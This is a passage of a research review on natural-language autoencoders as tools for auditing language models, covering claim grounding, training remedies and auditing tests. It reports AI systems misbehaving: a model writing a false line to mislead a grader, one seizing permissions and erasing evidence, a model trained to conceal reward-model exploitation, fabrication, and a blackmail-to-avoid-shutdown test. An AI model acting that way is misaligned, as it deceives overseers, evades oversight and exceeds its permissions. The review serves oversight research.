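The standard for support is strict, since even a sensible guess counts as unsupported if the text doesn't entail it. The continuation test is probably easy, because explanations tend to quote the text's last words. Still, the same explanations were enough to identify the continuation almost every time, even though most of their claims were wrong or unsupported.

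In one example, the source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is giving somebody's real name, but the names it suggests, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. A reconstructor could still recover much of the activation from the information that a person's real name comes here.

I don't think the rising rates contradict Anthropic's flat rate. The rising rates all come from small open models, and the judges and definitions also differ. A larger target model may store more details for the verbalizer to report, or Anthropic's measure may have missed a gradual change.

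### Flipping claims one at a time

Deleting a claim from an explanation tests whether including it helps the reconstruction, but not whether the reconstruction depends on what the claim asserts. For example, if a sentence in the explanation mentions King Jungjong, deleting it removes a hint that the text is about Korean royalty, while changing the name to King Sejong keeps that hint.

Dingeto used the second kind of edit, which he calls a flip, on the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model picked out the specific claims that seemed most salient, and another changed each one to a false alternative. As in his story experiments, a claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the floor-corrected cosine by more than a threshold. The explanations had a score of 0.84, yet very few of the 1,517 claims passed:

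| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, that is about 32 claims. Changing the name, number or place in any of the other 1,485 or so would have had little effect on the reconstruction.

The edits need checking. When a closed model wrote them, only 68.4% were valid. Most of the invalid edits changed neighbouring text as well as the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. For the reported results, Dingeto used an open model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. He also estimated the noise by measuring flips that carried no grounding signal, and 95% of these changed the score by less than 0.017, which is below his lowest threshold.

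The 2% is a lower bound because the test can miss grounded claims. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction, which recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5% (2.1/0.28). This estimate is rough because the control and the audit use different kinds of edit, but the test would have to be far less sensitive for most claims to be grounded.

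Many of the details probably weren't in the activation in the first place. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover specific facts and the general topic from activations at single positions. After correcting for chance, accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the topic. Reading a different layer didn't help the probes. The target model's own output step did slightly better near the end of the network. For 316 false claims where the correct answer was a single token, that token was among the model's 50 most likely words 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time at layer 27. (A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so these figures don't prove that the rest was absent.)

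This may explain why Anthropic's rate stayed flat. If the activation encodes "a Korean king" but not which one, the verbalizer can't learn to name the right king. An explanation without the name would reconstruct the activation about as well, but the warm start taught the verbalizer to write specific names, and the KL penalty discourages it from stopping. So true claims can help reconstruction more than false ones on average, even if training has no way to replace the false ones.

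Grounding and truth are separate properties, and an auditor would need to know both:

| | True of the text | False of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reconstruction depends on a correct claim | The reconstruction depends on false wording, such as a useful near miss or a private code |
| Ungrounded | The claim is correct, but the score gives no reason to believe it | The claim costs nothing, so training has no reason to remove it |

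Most of the audited claims fall in the bottom row. Dingeto tried to move claims out of that row by rewarding the verbalizer for grounding. The reward went up, but grounding did not improve in the independent audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a unit. Even when a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five sampled explanations, the rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

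Denamganaï found a similar gap when he tested whole explanations. For 40 conversations, he compared each explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor produced a vector closer to the original activation from the right explanation. He then compared explanations with fluent rewrites that changed one claim to something absent from the conversation. The unaltered explanation gave the closer vector only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 pairs, so we can't be confident that the result differs from chance.

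A weakness of his experiment is that it assumes the verbalizer's explanation is true. Given how often released NLAs confabulate, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and then there is little reason to expect the verbalizer's claim to give a better reconstruction. This problem doesn't affect the perfect score against other conversations. That score also shows why retrieval tests like Chalnev's are so easy to pass, since an explanation needs only the gist of its text to stand out from explanations of unrelated texts.

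### Identifying an activation without explaining it

These tests all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mostly want to know what the model is doing with the text, such as whether it is hiding something. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction gives even less support to claims about what the model is doing.

They imagine an explanation with two parts. One lists typical trigger words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other interprets the activation as the model's decision to soften bad news. The trigger words *identify* the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The interpretation *characterizes* the activation by giving its role in the model's behaviour. If the reconstructor needs only the trigger words, deleting the interpretation leaves the score unchanged. So does replacing it with a false one, such as that the model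 is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new wording doesn't change the reconstructed vector.

The argument depends heavily on that last condition. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, and it would probably produce different vectors for "deciding to soften bad news" and "estimating social class". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rewarded" with "penalized" in an explanation, the rebuilt vector changed enough that steering with the difference changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can change the reconstruction. They argue that the score then measures how close the words bring the vector to the original, so false wording that brings it equally close earns the same score.

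They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. They argue that if reconstruction depended on truth itself, deleting a false claim should have the same effect whether or not the claim was related to the text. Instead, the effects were ordered by the claims' closeness to the text, with true claims first, related false claims next and unrelated false claims last. True claims may come first simply because they are usually the closest. The experiment also didn't delete any claims about the model's processing, so it gives no direct evidence about them.

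I think the argument shows that a high FVE doesn't prove an explanation, but a close reconstruction is still evidence. If an explanation of a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" rebuilds the activation much better than the same explanation with "mouse", that is some reason to think the activation has more to do with rabbits than with mice. It isn't a reason to think that the model is *planning*, because a model that had merely noticed the word might have a similar activation.

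In each of their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the NLA, use the explanations to suggest a hypothesis and then look for support by steering the model, inspecting its training data or tracing its features. They don't rely on the reconstruction score to show that an explanation's claims are true.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and gone back to it afterwards. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, in which features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem. The graph also showed that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

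The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers conclude that Claude was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. This is a reasonable interpretation of when the word appears, but the graph provides little evidence about deception. It supports the explanations' account of the earlier answer, and corroborating one part of an explanation doesn't corroborate the rest.

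In the case of the Russian replies, the explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. This confirmed a prediction that could easily have been wrong, so it is stronger evidence than another method of reading the same activations would have provided.

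Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where auditors need them most. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLA explanations mention testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and tend to mention it less when the prompts are more realistic. But an activation that only encoded how artificial a prompt sounds would vary in the same way. These results are evidence of some internal difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that the difference is a belief.

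They propose three requirements for anyone who relies on NLA explanations:

- Test a sample of the characterizations by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.
- Report identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields, and mark untested characterizations as hypotheses.
- Publish the rate of false claims about the text, and treat it as the minimum error rate to expect for claims about the model's processing.

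The separate fields would be harder to produce than they sound, because many phrases belong in both. "The model expects the dynasty's name" identifies an unfinished name and describes what the model is doing about it. The proposed minimum isn't guaranteed either, because the fact that claims about processing are harder to check doesn't show that they are false more often. Even so, a reader who knew that three-quarters of the checkable claims lacked support would probably be more cautious about the uncheckable ones.

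### Rewarding true claims

The most direct remedy is to add truth to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished 500 iterations of joint training and trained them for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. For each activation, Claude read the preceding text, four continuations sampled from it and the eight competing explanations in random order. It gave each explanation a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy, which changed the reward to

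*r* = −(reconstruction error) + β(*s* − 5)/4

With β at 0.0213, a perfect score adds 0.0213 to the reward and the lowest score subtracts the same amount. The researchers chose this value so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The 50 iterations substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but results on the other evaluations didn't get meaningfully worse.

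Bazzani and Mossing had earlier penalized false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. One source text announced a university event with Cornell gift cards for the winner and said the Korean Language Program hoped to raise awareness. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty was more accurate but much less informative, calling the text an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, "involving Korean language or cultural participation". With only 50 supervised iterations, Claude's vagueness rating for the explanations rose from 3.2 to 3.6.

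A reward for truth alone is easy to satisfy with empty statements. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by the share μ of activations it is true of:

informativeness = −log μ

The claim "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0. A claim true of one activation in a thousand has an informativeness of 6.9 (using natural logarithms).

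Bazzani and Mossing's published instructions for the judge are meant to prevent this. They give vague statements almost no credit, reward claims that are both specific and correct, and penalize errors heavily. Vagueness can still be the best policy when the verbalizer can't determine the details. Suppose a correct detail gains one point, a wrong one loses one, and a vague statement gets nothing. Naming the university then raises the expected score only if the name would be right more than half the time. If the activation doesn't contain the name, "a university" is the most faithful answer available, so some of the extra vagueness may be an improvement.

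The instructions also tell the judge to ignore claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. An explanation therefore loses points for inventing the author's location but not for inventing the model's motives. This seems hard to avoid, but after such training, an explanation's accuracy about the text is weaker evidence that its other claims are accurate. Lek and colleagues worry instead that supervision based on the source text would pull explanations away from what a verbalizer can extract from the activation alone.

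Their own remedy changes what counts as a good reconstruction. With vectors of length 1, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve for an explanation *z* is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

where μ(*z*) is now the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. An explanation that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together. The expected error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer earns nothing for true and useful information.

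In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' method, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to use the text to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy is about halfway between east and north, the text "east or west" is enough to identify the direction as east, and the verbalizer is rewarded for it. Lek and colleagues report that Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in useful information on all three of their models. They also report that confabulation increased less and the explanations had fewer writing defects than with ordinary training. They acknowledge that the new reward still measures how well the text predicts the activation, so false wording can still increase it.

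### Training the target model instead

Dingeto concludes that the verbalizer is the wrong model to fix. Training the verbalizer won't make it reliably report a fact that the activation doesn't hold in an accessible form.

One way to change the target model would be to train it so that its activations move closer to their reconstructions. Dingeto tried this on his small story models, and it removed facts that probes could previously read. Newly trained probes failed too, so the information was gone, not moved. The model's ordinary predictions were no worse, so the usual training loss wouldn't have revealed the damage. Information missing from the explanation makes the reconstruction worse, and the target model can improve the reconstruction by no longer representing that information, which leaves less to explain.

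His alternative is RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). While the target model trains on ordinary text, small linear classifiers called heads read its activations at one layer and predict facts that the researchers have chosen. With *M* for the target model's weights, *P* for the heads' weights and *y* for the correct answers, the loss is

L(*M*, *P*) = L_text(*M*) + *w* · L_heads(*h*(*M*), *y*; *P*)

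The first term is the usual next-token loss, and *w* sets the weight of the second. Because the gradient of the second term reaches the target model, training changes the activations so that a linear classifier can extract the chosen facts from them. Training an NLA doesn't change the target model's activations, because the target model is kept frozen.

Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, using 64 common content words. The heads had to predict whether each word had occurred in the recent text, and which of the words, if any, had appeared eight tokens earlier. The answers come from the text itself, so they need no hand labeling. Rare words need extra weight in the loss, because if a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always answers "absent" is right 99% of the time and learns nothing. This happened in a run with 512 words, where the heads' loss fell but new probes could read no more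 information than before.

He then trained new NLAs on the RECAP model and on a control version of Pythia, and checked which of the words they named had really occurred in the previous 64 tokens:

| | Control | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words named that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Words present that the verbalizer named | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Probe's AUC for separating true from false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |

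The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would give 0.5. With RECAP, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. Dingeto also tested deliberately altered explanations and found that the probe on the RECAP model remained a much better guide to false claims than the reconstruction score.

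The verbalizer improves a lot, but more than half of the words it names are still false. The activation contains more information than the verbalizer conveys, since a probe that recovered the same share of the words gave correct answers about 80% of the time. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not close this gap. Dingeto therefore suggests having the verbalizer propose claims in English and the probe check them.

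Keeping 64 words readable raised the target model's prediction loss by about 0.01 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), which is too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the rise was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When training continued without the heads, most of the extra readability disappeared within 250 steps, though applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers would therefore have to keep using RECAP through later stages of training, and auditors couldn't add it to a finished model without training that model again.

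A bigger difficulty is that developers must choose which facts to make readable. Words that RECAP didn't target became no more readable than in the control, and a list of words is much easier to label than a motive. To make "the model suspects a test" readable, developers would need training examples labelled with the correct answer, which nobody has. RECAP also makes a fact readable without making the model use it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe could therefore confirm a claim about what the activation contains even if that content didn't affect the model's answer.

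## Do better reconstructions make explanations more useful for auditing?

An explanation with some wrong details can still help an auditor if it points to something worth checking. To measure how much NLAs help, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, so they can score the explanations separately from the reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five sets of such questions to test NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several stages of training. In one test, a transcript contains about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to one option in each. The square marks the correct answers throughout some transcripts and wrong answers throughout others, and the test measures whether the explanations show which. Scores on the five tests rose with FVE for all three models.

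Some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words. Reconstructions and explanations both improved during training, but this is only weak evidence that better reconstruction causes better explanations.

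FVE is a poor guide to which model's NLA is more informative. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models and training budgets differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but an NLA with a lower FVE could plausibly be more informative. Suppose a user's occupation accounts for 0.1% of the variance in an activation. An NLA with an FVE of 0.65 might mention the occupation, while one with an FVE of 0.75 might leave it out and describe the sentence structure in more detail.

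Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model would probably do well on all five tests just by reading the text. So the tests can show that one NLA is better than another, but not that an auditor needs one.

### An audit of a model with a planted motive

A harder test is an auditing game, in which an auditor has to find a flaw that researchers deliberately trained into a model. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

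The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the target's training data. To win, it had to go beyond listing the target's odd behaviours and find their common cause, which was that the target had learned about errors in reward models and was exploiting them.

Anthropic reports that when the auditor couldn't search the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. With the SAE, auditors found individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the general idea behind them.

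This is a large improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The improvement also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same target had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and each layer needs its own expensive training run.

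It's also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented paper, even though the NLA's own training texts never mentioned it. When an explanation named the Oxford study, the verbalizer might have decoded the study from the activation, or it might have decoded only signs of a strange recipe and filled in the rest from its weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the target was representing when it wrote the recipe.

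NLAs also raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data. But when it could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the Oxford paper, it did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. It often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. With all the data available, it mostly looked in the later stages of training and did worse. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found, so they helped mainly by connecting a behaviour to its cause.

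### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew the right answer in the auditing game because they had planted it, but they can't plant a model's suspicion that it is being tested. To compare signs of suspicion in evaluations and ordinary use, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing signs of suspicion if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations.

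Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and in 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never expressed suspicion in its output. Adding a steering vector for being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

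A transcript counts if any one of its 50 explanations mentions testing. That rule is arbitrary, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If a verbalizer wrongly mentioned testing in 0.1% of its explanations, about 5% of transcripts would still count (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in ordinary use shows that false alarms were rare there, but they could be more common on texts that merely look like exam questions.

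The method can also miss suspicion. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude openly expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This was partly because the 50 tokens rarely fell in the part of a long response where Claude expressed suspicion. But suspicion was missing even from the explanations of tokens right next to those statements.

Asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also work. The researchers prefer NLAs because a follow-up question lets the model draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie in its answer. Both are good reasons, but the researchers didn't compare the two methods.

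### Three tests based on auditing problems

Bazzani and Mossing designed their tests to resemble auditors' problems but have checkable answers. All the tests use Qwen3-8B as the target model.

The latent-knowledge test looks for facts that a model has picked up but can't report. It uses blog posts by authors in three age groups, book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers removed texts that gave away the author's age group, the period or the first language. They expected these attributes to help Qwen predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably hadn't taught it to talk about them. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to work out the attribute from the NLA's explanations of four to eight activations per text.

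They also asked Qwen itself the questions in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or the explanations. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given the explanations. This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal information missing from the target's own answers. But the verbalizer was also trained on summaries by a stronger model, which may have made it better at commenting on texts in general. A useful control would be to fine-tune a copy of Qwen on the same summaries, but give it the text instead of an activation.

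Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the texts directly. For these questions, an auditor with a model that strong would have less need for an NLA for Qwen. The NLA would be more valuable if the audited model were the strongest one available, but researchers would then need new questions, because the answers to the current ones wouldn't be latent knowledge for a model like Opus 4.8.

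The hint-influence test is about why a model gave a wrong answer. The researchers give Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square next to the correct option in the first 30 and next to a wrong option in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, it may have followed the square, or it might have answered incorrectly without it. The researchers check by asking again without the square. They count Qwen as influenced if it now answers correctly, and as not influenced if it gives the same wrong answer. Claude then has to distinguish these cases using the NLA's explanation at the last square.

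The earlier test with squares was only about whether they marked correct answers, a fact about the transcript. This one is about what Qwen would have done if the prompt had been different. The researchers used 438 cases of each kind and matched them for difficulty, so that Claude couldn't succeed just by noticing which questions were hard.

In the fabrication test, Qwen has to look up a fact, citation or status with a broken tool. The researchers keep the tasks on which Qwen reliably invents the missing information without admitting it. They check whether explanations of activations from the invented passage contain phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represents the information as fake. The check flags only about 1% of honest transcripts. The researchers used this test only to study the effect of averaging activations, because its results varied too much between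 training runs to compare different NLAs.

They also used several simpler tests. In the taboo test, Claude gets three guesses at a secret word that a fine-tuned version of Qwen has learned not to reveal. In the MATH test, Qwen answers a problem without writing any working, and Claude checks whether explanations from just before the answer mention a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt earlier used a similar test to look for hidden steps behind maths answers. A plausible technique isn't necessarily the one Qwen used. A verbalizer that recognized a question about the roots of a polynomial might mention Vieta's formula because the two often occur together.

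### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to improve the scores by changing what the verbalizer receives. Their baseline verbalizer reads one activation, from layer 24. The multilayer version reads 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but its reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer 24 activation.

The multilayer NLA was better than the baseline at revealing six of the secret words, which the baseline had found more easily in early layers. It was also better at naming concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12, as we would expect since it can read that layer. On the other tests it did about as well as the baseline or better.

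Their next version adds information from earlier tokens. For each position *t*, it computes a weighted sum over the layer-24 activations *hₛ* at all earlier positions:

*p* = Σ *aₛ* *V* *hₛ*, with *aₛ* proportional to exp(τ · cos(*hₜ*, *K* *hₛ*))

The weights *aₛ* add up to 1, and training sets the matrices *K* and *V* and the number *τ*. An earlier activation gets more weight when *K* maps it to a vector pointing in a similar direction to the current activation, and a larger *τ* concentrates the weight on the best matches. The verbalizer receives *p* as a 29th vector. This attention pooling improved results on the historical-period test and made little difference on the others.

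However, attention pooling also makes the explanations harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make its own inferences if it receives only one activation. With attention pooling, it can infer a book's date from an old spelling in one sentence and a horse-drawn coach in another, even if Qwen never combined these clues. The higher score might therefore reflect what the verbalizer inferred rather than what Qwen represented at that token. This may be fine for classifying a text, but not for determining what information a model had represented when it acted.

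The researchers' final recipe combines multilayer input and attention pooling with a short period of rewards for true claims. It beats the baseline on most tests, but not on those for hint influence or the age of blog authors.

They also looked for a way to cover long transcripts with fewer explanations. An NLA for a Claude model generates around 500 tokens about each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Mean-pooling rescales the activations in a window to length 1 and averages them, so one explanation covers the whole window. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 explanations instead of 10,000.

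Averaging is more likely to hide a feature that affects few tokens. A feature present at one of 16 positions contributes a sixteenth of its original strength to the average, whereas one present at all 16 keeps its full strength while unrelated details tend to cancel out. In the tests, explanations mentioned the secret word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows made it harder to find. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage, so wider windows made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage.

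Bazzani and Mossing then trained a multiscale NLA on both kinds of input. Three-quarters of its examples used one token position, and the rest used averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. With wide windows, it was better than the multilayer NLA at finding secret words and injected concepts. With a single position, the two did about equally well on most tests, but the multiscale NLA was better at the taboo test. The researchers don't know why.

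### Why a test score can stop rising

Every score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations of joint training. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the later results over four versions of the NLA, with three training runs for each, and found that the tests no longer moved together. They suggest a different reason for each pattern:

| Tests | Scores after iteration 100 | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hint influence, age of blog authors | roughly flat | The activations don't contain more of the information |
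| MATH, historical period | falling | The activations contain it, but reporting it earns too little reward |
| Secret words, injected concepts | rising for most of training | Training rewards it, but the NLA is still learning to report it |

Reconstruction kept improving while these scores fell, which is the clearest evidence against using FVE to decide when to stop training. Someone who compared the NLA checkpoints from iterations 100 and 500 and kept the one with the higher FVE would have chosen the worse one for dating a book.

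The 150-token limit may explain part of the fall. Suppose an early explanation uses 20 tokens to describe the style of the period and none to quote the exact words at the end of the passage. If quoting those words helps the reconstructor more, training will favor using the 20 tokens for that instead. The explanation then becomes more informative about the activation as a whole but less informative about the book's date. Bazzani and Mossing therefore suggest looking for a training objective closer to what auditors need.

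To explain the flat scores, they argue that the NLA may already extract all the information the activations contain. Even Opus 4.8, reading the text, was much worse at guessing a blogger's age than at identifying a historical period or first language, so it is plausible that Qwen's activations contain little about age. Training a probe on the same activations would test this directly. If the probe did much better than the NLA, the activations would have to contain information that the NLA misses.

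The hint's influence may be hard to judge from the activation, which could show that Qwen detected the square but not what it would have answered otherwise. Other research has found the same difficulty across a much wider range of behaviour.

### Whether explanations add anything to the transcript

Auditors usually have the transcript already, so an NLA is useful only if it adds information that the transcript lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs do this for behaviour that nobody had planted.

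In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a random number function. Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the call returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

AI agents found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each. In every experiment, they edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. Even the false claims were plausible, because an agent had thought them worth testing.

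Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle up to five times. Each NLA call returned explanations for up to 32 token positions. None of these tools improved its predictions for Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool.

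Opus used the tools' outputs, which sometimes helped, for example by revealing that the target had memorized something, but in other cases missed what mattered or misled it. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The NLA's outputs explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. In the Gemma example, an explanation that mentioned "max" and "min" would be little help, because Opus could already see those words in the transcript.

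The auditing game was different because the planted motive didn't appear in the conversation, and the target had learned a name for it from its training documents. A single phrase in an explanation could therefore reveal the motive. Karvonen and colleagues also question whether success on planted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones, since results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

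Their test covers only one use of an NLA, which is predicting the result of an experiment. They didn't let Opus edit the prompt or steer the target, because it could then have run the experiment itself. An auditor with access to the target would run the experiment, and might use an NLA to decide what to try. The study doesn't measure whether using an NLA leads auditors to choose better experiments.

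Denamganaï argues more generally that a monitor with access to both the transcript and the activations can outperform one that reads just the transcript only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Anyone can check "the user asks about trademarks" by reading the conversation, so an NLA adds nothing there. But the transcript may not settle a claim like "the model plans to mislead the user", so an NLA might help. By this argument, most of the tests with easily checked answers can't show the advantage that auditors hope for, and the claims where an NLA might help are the hardest to check.

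His own experiment with altered claims has the same limitation, because all the alterations were about the conversation. He didn't test how well a monitor would do by reading the conversation instead.

He also points out that an auditor needs more than a correct ranking. Suppose the true and false accounts score 0.80 and 0.79 for one conversation, and 0.60 and 0.59 for another. The true account scores higher both times, but any threshold low enough to accept the true account at 0.60 also accepts the false one at 0.79. Auditors often have to decide whether to believe a single claim, with no other claim to compare it to.

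Denamganaï suggests adding a term to NLA training that rewards explanations for distinguishing a true account from an equally specific false one. Researchers could do this for claims about the text, but not for claims about motives, because they can't label those as true or false.

### NLAs as a starting point for activation oracles

Even if an NLA's explanations are unreliable, its training might teach a general ability to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning verbalizers from four stages of training into activation oracles. All of these oracles did better than one trained from plain Opus 4.6. But more joint training didn't consistently help, and the oracle made from the warm-start verbalizer sometimes did better than those made from later ones.

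PastLens, a simpler starting point in which a model reproduces up to 50 preceding tokens, often did about as well. It needs no reconstructor or reinforcement learning. But on a test about hints, oracles that had started with two or three million PastLens examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

The researchers treat all these scores cautiously because rewording a question could shift them by about 10% in either direction. They conclude that starting from an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to get a strong oracle. The comparison shows that a model can learn to answer questions about activations without better reconstruction, but it doesn't show that PastLens could replace an NLA for open-ended exploration.

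### Use in current audits

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to investigate particular incidents. While training Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found a case where the model used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, and added a line to the script saying "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

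In another case, described by Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of the same model found a way to gain permissions it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as designed to look innocent.

In both cases the transcript already contained the suspicious act, and the NLA added a motive. The motive is plausible, but a person might well have inferred it from the transcript, and so might a verbalizer that had decoded only the act from the activation. The explanations would have been stronger evidence if they had mentioned the motive before the act occurred, or if they had led researchers to misconduct that the transcript didn't reveal.

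Demand for this kind of evidence seems likely to grow. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of misbehaviour and activation-based monitoring.

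NLAs could become more useful for auditing even if their explanations don't improve, because models' written reasoning may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a monitor that reads only transcripts will miss more of it. But researchers would also have less text to check NLA explanations against.

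## Can an edited explanation be used to change or compare models?

Because the reconstructor turns text into a vector, researchers can edit an explanation and see how the edit affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with two findings about Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted to test the explanations, not to outperform existing steering methods.

### From an edit to a steering vector

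The researchers take the verbalizer's explanation of an activation *h* and change a few words. The reconstructor reads both versions, and subtracting one output from the other gives the direction of the edit:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They rescale this vector and add it to the original activation, at the same layer and token:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

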